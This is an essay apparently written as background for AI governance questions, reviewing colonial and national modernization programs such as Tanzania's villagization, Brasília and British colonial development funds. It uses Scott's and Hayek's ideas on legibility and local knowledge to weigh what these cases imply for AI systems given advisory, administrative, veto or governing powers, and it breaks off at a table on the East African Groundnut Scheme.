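# What state-led and colonial modernization programs teach about benevolent AI intervention

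## Modernization from above and the question it raises for AI

A modernization program is a large effort by a state, colonial power or mission to change how a population lives, which its organizers justify as good for that population. Governments have moved scattered farmers into planned villages, as Tanzania did in the 1970s, and built capitals on empty land, as Brazil did with Brasília. Missionaries and officials have put children in boarding schools to raise them in another culture. Agronomists have told peasants what to plant. Some of these efforts made people healthier and richer, many disappointed even their designers, and a few did enormous harm.

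This history bears on artificial intelligence because AI systems might come to hold broad powers to improve people's circumstances. Like the earlier improvers, such a system would act on a whole population from above, with more technical skill than the people affected and on the premise that it was helping them. But a colonial district officer had poor information, a career to protect and a distant treasury to satisfy. An AI system might have far better information, have no interests of its own, and hold more power than any colonial office did.

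So the analogy has to hold for each cause of failure separately. If a program failed because its sponsors wanted revenue, an AI system without that motive may avoid the same failure. If it failed because nobody at the centre knew the soil, the result would depend on what an AI could find out. If it failed because people resented strangers running their lives, better knowledge and purer motives may not help much.

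### Colonial rule, national planning and aid

The cases come from three settings, which differ in who holds power over whom. Under colonial rule, a foreign state governs through officials who answer to a capital overseas. The governed cannot vote these officials out and seldom have a say in the plans. In *The Origins of Foreign Aid*, a preliminary study of Britain's colonial development funds, Queralt (2023) notes that local populations had little or no part in designing the schemes, which colonial officials sent through the governor to London.

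After independence, national governments planned for their own citizens. They had a much better claim than colonial governments to speak for the people they were moving or teaching, but they also adopted much of colonial thinking. Hodge (2016), in *Writing the History of Development (Part 2)*, treats the failures of development as those of an imperial project first and a nationalist one afterwards.

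Aid projects are narrower, usually covering one sector or region for a few years. An outside donor pays, and the recipient government agrees to the project. The government can refuse, at least formally, but a villager in the project area may have no more say than under the empire. The settings also overlap, as when Britain closed its colonial fund in 1970 and moved what remained into ordinary overseas aid.

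### From civilizing mission to development

For much of the nineteenth century, European powers described conquest as a civilizing mission, a duty to bring Christian and European ways to peoples who supposedly lacked them. Liberals made the case too, including John Stuart Mill, who defended despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. Governments rarely budgeted for the mission. According to Morgan's *Colonial Development* (1964), the rule in the British Empire was that a colony should have only the services it could afford from its own revenue.

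A more practical version appeared around 1900. Joseph Chamberlain, Britain's colonial secretary from 1895 to 1903, wanted the state to invest in railways, tropical medicine and agricultural research to open up what he called the empire's "undeveloped estates". In the Netherlands East Indies, now Indonesia, reformers won an Ethical Policy under the slogan "irrigation, education, and emigration". Hodge dates the colonial beginnings of development as a deliberate state policy to these years.

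Trusteeship is the doctrine that a more advanced people may rule a less advanced one to improve it, until it can rule itself. After the First World War, the victors wrote this doctrine into a treaty. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* described the inhabitants of the territories that the defeated powers had lost as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and entrusted their "tutelage" to "advanced nations" acting on the League's behalf.

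The article sorted peoples by "stage of development". Some former Ottoman communities would be provisionally recognized as nations and receive "administrative advice and assistance" until they could stand alone. In Central Africa, the supervising power, called the mandatory, would run the administration. In South West Africa and some Pacific islands, it could govern under its own laws, as part of its own territory. A permanent commission examined annual reports on the mandates and advised the League's Council, but each mandatory wrote the report on its own conduct. The article included no test for when a people could stand alone and named nobody to make that judgment.

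Britain was late to fund development in its colonies, and did so partly under pressure. The Colonial Development Act of 1929 set aside up to £1 million a year. Riots in the West Indies then led to a royal commission in 1938. In 1940 a new Act raised the ceiling to £5 million a year and extended the funding to schooling, health and other welfare spending. By 1970, Queralt reports, Britain had transferred £362 million to 54 territories through more than 1,600 schemes. *Colonial public finances in British and French West Africa* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps, 2018) found the same surge in the colonies' own accounts, with public spending per head in thirteen colonies quadrupling between the end of the Second World War and independence.

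The United States joined in when President Truman, in the fourth point of his January 1949 inaugural address, promised to share American science and industry with "underdeveloped areas". Congress authorized $35 million for this Point Four Program in 1950. According to the Truman Library's *The Challenge of International Aid*, officials in 1952 were still hoping to get a few pilot programs in place.

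Meanwhile, American social scientists developed modernization theory, which was at its height in the late 1950s and the 1960s. It held that societies move along a common path from "traditional" to "modern" and that outside help can speed them up. Walt Rostow, an economic historian who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the best-known version in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). He laid out five steps: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption of the kind Americans already enjoyed. Kennedy declared the 1960s the "Development Decade" and founded new aid agencies. According to American Foreign Relations' *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*, the theory provided their design and justification.

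It also shaped the Strategic Hamlet Program, which resettled Vietnamese villagers in fortified settlements. Hodge's *Writing the History of Development (Part 1)* reports the historian Michael Latham's finding that when such programs began to falter, critics blamed corruption and poor coordination but did not question the underlying assumptions.

Doubts about development spread in the 1970s, and by the 1980s and 1990s it had critics across the political spectrum. The economist P. T. Bauer argued that aid tended to hold back growth, because it went to governments and drew effort away from productive work. The anthropologist James Ferguson, who studied projects in Lesotho between 1975 and 1984, argued that development agencies turned poverty from a political problem into a technical one. Wolfgang Sachs wanted to drop the idea of development altogether.

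Hodge is also wary of these critics. Those who rejected development wholesale offered little to replace it, and they tended to romanticize villages and overlook the conflicts inside them. The retreat from state planning also brought change from above, this time based on markets. In the 1980s the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made loans conditional on cuts in public spending, privatization and devaluation, and Hodge judges that this appeared to do more harm than good in many countries. Modernization theory lost its academic standing in the 1970s but kept much of its influence on policy, which *Modernization Theory Never Dies* attributes largely to the theory's optimistic story.

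### Good intentions mixed with other aims

Hardly any of these programs aimed only to help people. Truman said that the "old imperialism" of exploitation for foreign profit had no place in American plans, but Milestone Documents' *Harry S. Truman* lists deterring communism and expanding American trade among Point Four's purposes, alongside helping humanity. Britain's 1929 Act was openly intended both to develop the colonies and to create jobs in Britain, where unemployment was high.

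People at the time already disagreed about how to weigh the two aims. Malcolm MacDonald, introducing the 1940 bill in Parliament, said that the 1929 law had mainly been a scheme to reduce British unemployment. Morgan thinks this is unfair to the people who passed it, and points out that the committee in charge interpreted its job broadly and paid for water supplies and medical training.

The French accounts are harder to dispute. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs France's public spending on its empire from budget archives for 1833 to 1962. This spending came to 1.3% of French GDP, and 82% of it was military. Development aid came to 0.2% of GDP. Spending rose to 3.2% of GDP after 1946, mostly because of the wars against independence in Indochina and Algeria. For French West Africa, *The Black Man's Burden* (Huillery, 2014) finds that France supplied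 about 2% of the colonies' revenue, while the salaries of French civil servants took up a disproportionate share of what African taxpayers paid.

Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps (2021), in *Fiscal Capacity and Dualism in Colonial States*, conclude that high wage costs kept the French colonies thinly administered even in the last, "developmentalist" decades of colonial rule. According to an earlier draft, spending benefited settlers and investors first, through railways and harbours for mines and plantations, and through city services at French standards.

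*Rethinking 'Late Colonialisms' in Africa* (Jerónimo and Livsey, 2025) describes how colonial governments in their final decades often combined welfare schemes with military repression. Historians call this "repressive developmentalism".

Not all of these programs' failures, therefore, are evidence against benevolence. A railway that ran from a mine to a port and left the villages along it poor did what its backers wanted, so it does not show that good intentions go wrong.

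This excuse has limits, though. Queralt describes the 1929 Act as a bargain between politicians who wanted British jobs and others who sincerely cared about the colonies. The sincere ones also backed schemes that failed. Mixed motives may also be normal among people with the means to remake a society. An AI system might have no greed of its own, but some company or government would build it, pay for it and decide where to use it.

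### A ladder of powers

Benevolent AI intervention, as a term, covers action by an AI system with broad powers that changes people's circumstances and aims to benefit them. "Broad powers" can mean very different things. Take a dry river valley where farmers compete for water, and suppose that an AI system is supposed to help. It could have any of four levels of power:

- Advising. The system tells farmers and the water office when to irrigate and what to sow. They can ignore it.
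- Administering a service. It opens and closes the sluices itself, under rules that officials wrote and can rewrite. A farmer who loses out can complain to those officials.
- Vetoing human decisions. Officials still decide, but the system can block a new dam or a new water law, and they cannot overrule it.
- Governing. It writes the water law, settles who farms where, and moves people if its plan calls for that. No human body stands above it.

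Each step up removes one of the ways people can refuse. Paternalism, overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good, is hard to practise through advice alone and easy at the top step. Handover is the deliberate decision to give AI systems some or all of the power to govern. It has advocates and opponents, and some of the opponents argue from colonial history.

An intervention's formal rank can understate how much control it involves, however. Under Article 22 the former Ottoman territories were supposed to receive only "advice and assistance", but in one of them, Iraq, Britain spent the 1920s and early 1930s trying to build a state to its own design. A British colony that needed a grant to balance its budget also came under the control of the Treasury in London, and Morgan records that governors did all they could to avoid asking for one. Advice from an AI system could become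 a form of control in a similar way, for instance if the only bank in the valley refused to lend to farmers who ignored it.

### How economists look for causes in history

Judging whether a program succeeded or failed means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Economists call the latter the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and most of economists' methods are ways of estimating it.

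The cleanest method is the randomized trial. Researchers might take 200 villages and choose 100 by lot to get a new school. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be much alike on average in wealth, soil, ambition and even things nobody measured. If a later gap between them is larger than chance would normally produce (a "statistically significant" gap), the schools probably caused it. Empires and planning ministries seldom assigned their programs by lot, so the evidence from trials is mostly about recent aid projects.

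When places are not chosen by lottery, the main danger is selection bias, because the places that got the program already differed from the rest. Queralt finds, for example, that Britain's development funds went disproportionately to poorer colonies with weaker administrations. Anyone who simply compared colonies would see more poverty where there was more aid, and might conclude that aid makes people poor, even if every pound had helped. If officials had favoured the most promising colonies, the same comparison would have made aid look more effective than it was.

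Economic historians therefore look for accidents that exposed some people to a program but not others like them. A colonial border can do this by placing neighbouring villages under different empires. One study compares colonial policies on either side of the border between French and British Togo.

Researchers can also compare changes over time. Suppose literacy rises from 20% to 35% in districts with a program and from 25% to 30% in districts without one. The first group gained 15 points and the second 5, so the estimated effect is 10 points. This estimate is right only if literacy would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the program. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before the program began, but they can't prove that those trends would have stayed similar afterward.

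Studies often report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. If exam marks follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, about two thirds of pupils score between 400 and 600. A program that raises marks by 0.2 standard deviations adds 20 marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle to ahead of about 58% of the original group. Readers can use this unit to compare effects on different outcomes, such as test scores, income and trust.

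None of these methods has an adequate comparison group for colonial rule as a whole. *Measuring extractive institutions*, a study of trade in French Africa, points out that every colony had institutions designed to extract wealth, so there is no untouched group for comparison. Queralt says it is impossible to study how these countries would have fared without colonial rule. Research can show which of two empires left villages along a border more literate, but not whether those villages would have done better under neither empire.

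## Legibility and high modernism: Tanzania's villages and Brasília

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, gives the best-known general account of why programs like these fail. The account rests on two ideas, legibility and high modernism, that readers often conflate.

A society is legible to the extent that a central authority has simplified and recorded it, and can therefore understand and steer it. Early modern societies were barely legible to their kings, who had no reliable list of their subjects or map of who farmed which field, so they taxed by guesswork and sometimes punished towns by billeting troops there. Over time, permanent surnames, standard weights, land registers and censuses gave officials information about the country that they could use from their desks.

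High modernism is confidence that experts can redesign a whole society by scientific plan. Scott calls it a faith because its followers relied on the prestige of science without being as skeptical as scientists. They also tended to judge a village or farm by its appearance, assuming that one laid out in straight lines would work well.

A census makes people legible without redesigning their lives. An enumerator records that a family of six lives on a hillside with two goats, and the family goes on as before. Officials can later use the register to vaccinate the children or to conscript them. High modernism begins when somebody in the capital decides that the family should live beside the road, in a numbered house, and grow cotton. The distinction isn't always clear, since records with legal force can change what they describe. If a land map allows only one owner per field, a field that a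 village used in common becomes somebody's property once the courts rely on the map. Still, an AI system could read every record in a district without having any plan for the people who live there.

### A forest made to fit its tables

Scott's model case is forest management in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials saw that wood was running short and their treasuries depended on it. They valued a forest by one number, the yearly revenue from its timber. They overlooked the fodder, thatch, fruit, firewood, medicines and resin that villagers got there, because these brought in little or no revenue.

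To measure a forest, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot and tag every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size he had tagged. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

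The third step was to grow forests that fitted the tables. Foresters cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce was the favourite because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. A crew with little training could run the forest from written rules.

This worked for a long time. A single crop could take eighty years to mature. The first crop reversed the decline in the wood supply and made so much money that few landowners wanted mixed forest back. Foresters trained in Germany's methods took those methods to France, the United States and British India. But nearby peasants lost their grazing and much else from the start.

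The foresters' own losses came with the second planting. The first spruces had grown well partly by using up soil the old mixed forest had built. Many of the insects, birds and fungi that had renewed the soil disappeared with the undergrowth and dead wood. Trees of one age and species also blew down together in storms and fed the same pests. A specialist Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. German foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes and having schoolchildren look after transplanted ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species.

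Scott thinks that planned villages and cities fail in much the same way. A plan covers the few things its designers count, while daily life depends on many others that nobody wrote down. He compares this to a work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow the rule book exactly and production nearly stops, because it had always relied on improvisations that the rules leave out. The forest is limited as evidence about people, though, because people can complain, move away or work badly on purpose, and spruces can't. The foresters also succeeded by their own standards for a human lifetime, which was rare among planned villages.

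### Four conditions for disaster

Plenty of governments keep records and hire confident planners without ruining anybody. For what Scott calls a full-fledged disaster, he thinks four things have to come together:

- Administrative simplification, the recording and standardizing that makes a society legible.
- A high-modernist ideology.
- An authoritarian state that is able and willing to force its plans on people.
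- A weak civil society, meaning that unions, churches, parties and other groups outside the state cannot resist.

Scott regards legibility as an ordinary tool of government, which welfare programs need as much as tyrants do. He says even high modernism can lead to useful reforms where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens.

Scott makes the strong claim that all four are necessary for disaster. Testing it would mean looking for disasters in which one of them was missing, but his book mostly examines schemes that went wrong with all four more or less present. He also wrote a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge regional development project in a democracy, but cut it for length.

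Ideology seems the least necessary of the four elements. Scott considers South Africa's forced removals under apartheid far more brutal and economically destructive than what happened in Tanzania, and they required no vision of a better life for the people removed. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes a passage from a later chapter in which Scott lists three elements instead of four, folding the ideology into a general ambition to put society in administrative order. The ideology does explain why people who meant well would do such things, so it matters more for a question about benevolence than for a theory of disasters in general.

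Democracies have also cleared people out of their homes for the sake of improvement. *The long-run implications of slum clearance* (LaVoice, 2024) studied the American federal program that followed the Housing Act of 1949 and found that, among neighbourhoods with similar blight, Black ones were twice as likely as white ones to be targeted for clearance. One can defend the theory by saying that this fell short of a full disaster, or that civil society was weak among those residents. But then the third and fourth conditions become one condition, whether the people affected can refuse.

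A utopian plan is much less dangerous when its author can only give advice, which is the weakest of the powers an AI system might hold.

### Tanzania: from persuasion to force

Villagization means moving scattered rural people into planned villages, by persuasion or force. Scott chose Tanzania's campaign partly because the state was relatively benign and weak, and ran the campaign largely as a welfare project. Bad motives therefore explain less of what went wrong there than in most of his other cases.

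When mainland Tanzania became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, the country's leader, argued the next year that unless they lived in villages, the government could not provide them with schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity, and they could not use tractors. In 1967 he added a socialist reason, arguing that if farming went on as it was, some farmers would get rich and the rest would end up working for them. He wanted people to live and farm together in *ujamaa* villages, from the Swahili word for familyhood.

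At first, the move to villages was supposed to be voluntary. Nyerere imagined a few families moving closer together, starting a shared plot and attracting others by their success. "Socialist communities cannot be established by compulsion," he said. But he added that the government might have to make farmers grow a certain crop until they saw that it was good for them.

Fifteen villages in the remote south-west had already begun practising the rural socialism Nyerere described, starting on their own initiative in 1960. Nyerere praised one of them as a place to see it in action. Then officials ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers thought tobacco took too much work and made no profit. They protested, and the ruling party banned their association and seized its assets.

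Few other farmers came forward. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a dry central region, should move to ujamaa villages within fourteen months. Dodoma had suffered a famine the year before, and officials let people know that only those in the villages would get famine relief in future. In December 1973 he made village living compulsory across the country. The militia and the army supplied the trucks. Officials told people to take down their houses and load them up, or have it done for them. They burned many homes so that nobody could go back.

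Estimates of how many people moved vary widely. Scott says at least 5 million. *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu and Kazianga, 2017) gives 11 million in about two years and 13 million by 1976, and African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) mentions estimates of 80 to 90% of the rural population. Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting everyone in a registered village as having moved. Nyerere reported about 2 million village residents in 1973 and later 13 million, a rise of 11 million. But in rich and densely settled areas such as Kilimanjaro, officials often just declared existing settlements to be planned villages. Most of those who did move went five miles or less.

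Moving a farmer even five miles could be enough to ruin the farm. Before the villagization campaign, according to a United Nations University account, most of the country practised shifting cultivation, in which farmers periodically clear new land and let the old recover. Herders moved with the seasons. The new villages were permanent, but about 60% of them stood on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation.

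Planning teams had a single day per village in Dodoma, and the national campaign stretched them even thinner. They preferred sites along main roads, where officials could easily reach and watch people. Some villages were a single row of houses several miles long, and many were far from water and firewood. Scott describes officials moving farmers from the flood land they had depended on every year to poor soil on higher ground. People who lived a long walk from their fields could not guard their crops against pests. Crowding helped spread cholera among people and other epidemics among their livestock. Fixed ranches were a disaster for the Maasai, who lived by moving their herds.

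### What villagization did to farming

Tanzania had to import large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Villagization is an obvious possible cause, but drought was also reported in those years, and the world oil price roughly quadrupled within months.

Drought is the weaker alternative explanation for the food shortages. The United Nations University reports that Andrew Coulson, who wrote a political economy of Tanzania, compared the shortages with rainfall figures for the decade and found that the figures did not support it.

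The oil shock is harder to rule out. Most peasants farmed with hand tools and bought little fuel, so it probably did more damage to transport and the government's budget than to the harvest. But it hit the whole country at once, so we can't separate its effects from those of villagization using national totals. Comparing districts where officials moved people with districts they left alone would be better, but officials mostly spared the rich cash-crop districts, which would probably have done better anyway.

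The timing also suggests that villagization was not the only cause. Food imports began before most people had moved. Output of two export crops, coffee and cotton, had also already shrunk under the government's 1969 to 1974 plan, which called for them to grow by 6% and 16% a year. After the moves, farmers turned further towards food. According to the United Nations University, the area under cereals, roots and pulses grew by 61% between 1975 and 1980, while coffee and cotton kept missing their targets, mainly because peasants were determined to feed themselves first. Villagization most likely made an existing food shortage a good deal worse, but nobody has been able to determine by how much.

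Communal farming, the main socialist element of the scheme, never took hold. Villagers put their effort into their private plots, and by 1979 communal land supplied only about 5% of the country's farm output.

Those private plots may have had a lasting effect. Under customary law, clan heads had allocated the land. In the new villages, each household got its own plot, at first about two acres, with an official record. To find out whether this still made a difference more than thirty years later, Makamu and Kazianga used national surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 to compare farmers in villages the campaign created with farmers in other nearby villages.

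In the villagized places, rural landowners were about 10 percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it. They were 2.8 points more likely to plant trees, an increase of about a quarter, and 4.5 points more likely to leave land fallow. The largest gap, 22 points, was in the use of improved maize seed. More households belonged to savings and credit groups, and women were more likely to own a plot. Yet the villagized farms did not produce more per hectare. The two economists suggest this is partly because trees and fallowing protect land more than they raise its yield.

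These results are weaker than they look because officials did not choose villages at random. Comparing near neighbours removes some differences in soil and climate, but the villages may have differed in other ways before anyone moved. As a check, Makamu and Kazianga randomly split the untouched villages into two groups and found no differences between them. But we would expect a random split to show no differences, so the check provides little evidence about whether the villagized places were different to begin with.

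Nyerere wanted to stop Tanzania from becoming a country of individual farmers with capitalist incentives, but if the effect is real, the most durable economic benefit of his campaign seems to have been private property in land. That benefit went largely to people who farmed there decades after others had lost their homes and harvests because of the campaign in the 1970s.

### Brasília and the city around it

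Brazil's new capital, Brasília, was a more cheerful project, and nobody was forced to move there. Juscelino Kubitschek, president from 1956 to 1961, had promised "fifty years of progress in five". The architects Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer followed the doctrines of Le Corbusier, the Swiss-French architect who wanted to discard existing cities and start from scratch. Costa and Niemeyer could do so because the site was an empty plateau nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, and the state owned all the land.

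Brasília's plan put housing, work, shopping, recreation and government in separate zones and linked them with roads for cars. Residents would live in apartment blocks grouped into *superquadras* of 1,500 to 2,500 people, each with its own nursery and primary school. Every four *superquadras* would share a secondary school, a cinema, a social club and sports grounds. Everyone would have similar housing and 25 square metres of green space. Scott, who criticizes the design, still calls it rational, healthy and rather egalitarian.

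His account of life there comes mostly from the anthropologist James Holston, who found that people missed street corners. In older Brazilian cities, people shopped, flirted, played cards and ran into friends in the streets and squares. In Brasília, they usually had to arrange to meet, at home or at work. The first residents made up a mock illness, *brasilite*, to describe how this felt. When Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in the apartment blocks, to draw a home, they all drew a free-standing house with a pitched roof.

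Those complaints came from people who had moved from livelier cities, and who also had clean air, nearby schools and no traffic jams. The complaints show what the planners left out, but not that residents were worse off on balance, and there is no second capital built differently to compare with Brasília.

The planners had also assumed that the builders would go home. More than 60,000 workers came, soon outgrew their temporary camp, and put up houses on land the plan had not given them. They then organized and demanded services and legal title. Politicians wanted their votes, so the workers got much of what they asked for. By 1980, 75% of Brasília's population lived in unplanned settlements, and the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people it was meant for. The rich also built private houses and clubs outside the planned city.

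The contrast between Brasília and Tanzania's villages fits Scott's conditions well. Brasília had an ambitious plan and planners who controlled the site, but Brazil also had fairly competitive elections and citizens who could resist, and the result was a disappointing city with long commutes for the poor. In Tanzania, a member of parliament who sided with villagers in a dispute over communal land was barred from running again.

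### Relocation studies with a comparison group

Tanzania and Brasília are single cases, described mostly by critics. Economists have since made much more careful measurements of some smaller schemes for moving or rehousing the poor.

The cleanest test is a housing lottery in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (Barnhardt, Field and Pande, 2017) followed 497 slum dwellers, 110 of whom had won the chance to move into better housing on the edge of the city. After fourteen years the winners had better housing, but their incomes were no higher than the losers' and their children were no better educated. They were also more cut off from relatives and members of their caste, and could rely less on them for informal insurance, such as help during an illness or after losing a job. Of the winners, 34% had never moved in, and another 32% had moved in and later left.

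These families could turn down the offer if they thought it was a bad one, so the harm was small. In Santiago, Chile, families had much less choice. Between 1979 and 1984 the military government set out to clear the city's slums and make their residents homeowners. About a third of the families got housing where they already lived. The rest had to move, mostly to the outskirts, and could not choose where.

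Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera (2025), in *Sent Away*, traced 33,624 children from both groups into adulthood. The government had tended to clear slums on riverbanks, beside motorways or on valuable land, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They therefore estimated each slum's odds of being cleared from features like these, and compared children from slums with equal odds. In the newest version, they report that the displaced children got 0.62 fewer years of schooling and earned 10.2% less. In the earlier version, they estimated the loss by age 60 at about $19,000 per child, nearly twice what the family's house had cost.

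Both groups received houses of similar size and quality, so an official counting houses would have seen no difference between them. The damage came from things the official would not count, so this is some of the best evidence for Scott's general mechanism. Distance from the old neighbourhood and from the city centre, broken social ties, poorer surroundings and larger housing projects together accounted for about 65% of the loss in earnings. When the city later built metro stations near some of these projects, the earnings gap there shrank by 20 to 40%.

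Santiago also shows that force and a silenced public do not always end in catastrophe. The residents lived under a dictatorship and could not oppose the policy, and their children suffered a serious and lasting loss, but nothing like a famine. That loss is relative to rebuilding the slums in place. The study had no comparison group of slums that the government left alone, so it cannot show whether the displaced children ended up worse off than if the government had done nothing.

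### Planning the streets and leaving the houses

In the 1970s and 1980s, while the countryside was still recovering from villagization, the Tanzanian government and the World Bank tried a more modest approach, called sites and services, in seven cities. They marked out plots, built roads (mostly unpaved) and laid water mains on twelve empty sites at the edges of these cities. People then paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses.

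Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, looked at these sites again in the 2010s. They compared buildings just inside each site's boundary with buildings just outside it, on land that had also been empty at the start. Houses inside the boundary were larger, better built and more regularly laid out, and more had electricity. The roads and water mains had lasted. In Dar es Salaam, the planned plots had gained at least $75 to $100 per square meter in land value, against costs of no more than $13.

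Some of the gap in housing quality reflects who moved in. The planned areas attracted better-educated people, although about 45% of the adults there had no more than primary schooling. When Michaels and colleagues allowed for differences between owners, the gap shrank by at most a third. They think roads and secure plots made it worth building good houses, whose owners then had reason to look after the roads.

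These neighbourhoods were highly legible, with surveyed plots in regular rows, and much of their value seems to have come from that legibility. This is awkward for anyone who reads Scott as opposed to grids. The planners standardized what neighbours find hard to agree on themselves, such as where the road goes and where one plot ends, and left the rest open.

The same program brought roads and water to twelve existing squatter areas but gave them no formal plots. Housing there ended up no better than in nearby areas, and sometimes worse, and much of the infrastructure seems to have decayed. Michaels and colleagues are cautious about this finding because people already lived in these areas, which makes it hard to find suitable comparisons. Gertler, Gonzalez-Navarro and colleagues found the opposite in Chile (*In-situ Upgrading or Population Relocation?*, 2025). Unlike relocation, upgrading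 slums on site brought lasting gains in housing and in residents' economic position, and it cost about a third less per household. The difference may be entirely because the Chilean families became owners of new homes with water, power and sewage, in a richer country.

Planning only the streets clearly did better than planning nothing, at least on empty land beside a growing Tanzanian city. But Michaels and colleagues had no finished housing estates to compare with the self-built houses, so they can't say whether planning the houses too would have worked better. Finished housing can work. Colombia gave away finished homes in desirable areas by lottery, and *The Effects of Public Housing on Children*, by Camacho, Duque and colleagues, found that winning raised high school graduation by 7 percentage points, or 17%. The winners also had shorter commutes.

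Location seems to matter more than who builds the houses. The Colombian homes were in places where people wanted to live, while those in Ahmedabad and most of those for displaced families in Santiago were on the outskirts. The Tanzanian plots were on the outskirts too, but people chose to buy them. Leaving the houses to residents helps when planners are unsure what people need, since a family can add a room or open a shop as its life changes, but it can do very little about a site that is too far from work.

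## Local knowledge: what planners could not learn from the centre

Farmers could have predicted much of what went wrong in Tanzania's planned villages. They knew which fields flooded and how close to their crops they had to live to keep pests away. Critics of planning often say that governments lack this local knowledge, the practical knowledge that people on the ground have of particular places, people and circumstances. But governments can lack it for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

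Some knowledge is dispersed among many people, as when each farmer in a district knows the depth of one well and nobody knows the depth of them all. A funded survey can collect it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but can't fully put it into words. A herder may see from the way a cow walks that it is falling ill, and a surveyor could ask questions for a week without learning to see the same thing. Some knowledge goes out of date before a report can reach the centre, so even an accurate survey of the wells gives last month's water levels. People also hide information, and a farmer who thinks the tax collector will read the survey has good reason to undercount his goats.

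### Hayek's case against the central planner

The classic account of the problem is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek against planning a whole economy from one office. Hayek began by conceding that if one mind had all the facts about resources and what everybody wanted, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic.

His first premise is that no one person ever has all the facts. They exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by different people, and only those people know how much they want one thing compared with another.

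Hayek also argues that much of the knowledge planners lack isn't scientific. A government can hire good scientists, though it has to know how to pick them. It is much less likely to know that a certain machine is standing idle, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek thinks practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that no one else has. Society benefits from it only if the person who has it makes the decisions that depend on it or willingly helps to make them.

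Circumstances also keep changing. If they didn't, planners could spend years collecting facts and then draw up one permanent plan. Hayek says national statistics make an economy look steadier than it is because the totals hide constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in the same day another fails to deliver.

The last premise is that statistics leave out details a decision may depend on, because a clerk has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways to produce them. Two villages may each report 500 acres of farmland even though one of them floods every April. Hayek concluded that the centre has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

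But the man on the spot can't see beyond his own surroundings, and Hayek argued that prices make up for this. If a source of tin dries up somewhere in the world, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

The case for leaving decisions to people on the spot is broader than the case for prices. Prices reflect only the wants that people can pay for. If a large estate upstream takes a village's water, the villagers may need it more but be unable to outbid the estate. Many of the things Prussian villagers took from the old forests had little or no price. Hayek's point about statistics depends partly on what a central office can collect and process, so it could be weaker for an AI system than it was for clerks in 1945.

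### Scott's metis and DeLong's complaint

Scott calls local knowledge metis, after the skill the Greeks attributed to Odysseus. He contrasts it with the technical knowledge of scientists and officials, and thinks most metis is too detailed and too dependent on practice to write down as simple rules. Workers withhold this knowledge in a work-to-rule strike.

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Bradford DeLong complains that Scott restates the case Hayek and Ludwig von Mises made against socialist planning decades earlier, but hardly mentions them. The index of *Seeing Like a State* has no entry for Mises and only a handful for Hayek, and Scott never cites Hayek's 1945 essay. DeLong, who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, suspects that Scott was afraid of being taken for a free-market conservative.

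Scott says in his introduction that he is not arguing for unfettered markets, because he thinks big companies standardize people and places much as states do. DeLong thinks Scott hasn't shown this. He argues that shoppers buy the tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap, and that firms that try to turn workers into automatons usually fail and lose business to competitors that value their workers' skills. DeLong also notes that Scott doesn't mourn every lost skill, since few people want to go back to lighting fires with flint or darning stockings.

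DeLong seems right about the debt, but he goes too far in treating the two arguments as identical. Anyone could report Hayek's half-empty ship in one sentence, but much of metis can't be conveyed that way. A planner with instant reports from everywhere would know about the ship and still not be able to farm a Tanzanian hillside. DeLong's point about competition also depends on customers and workers being able to go elsewhere, which villagers facing a government ministry usually can't do.

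### Three million acres of groundnuts

The most famous example of planners who didn't know the land is the East African Groundnut Scheme, which the British government ran in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) in the late 1940s. The idea came from Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, which belonged to the margarine and soap maker Unilever. In early 1946, when Britain was badly short of edible fats, Samuel flew over Tanganyika and saw what looked like miles of empty bush. He proposed that the state grow groundnuts (peanuts) there on a vast scale.

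The government sent out a team under John Wakefield, an agronomist who had worked in Tanganyika for 18 years. The team travelled 10,000 miles by air and 3,000 by road and rail in nine weeks. It returned with an even bigger plan to clear 3.21 million acres, mostly in Tanganyika, and divide them into 107 units of 30,000 acres each. According to *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (Esselborn, 2013), the planners chose not to run a pilot project. One member of parliament later defended this by saying that digging up a cabbage patch teaches you very little about farming 100,000 acres.

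| | Plan | Result |
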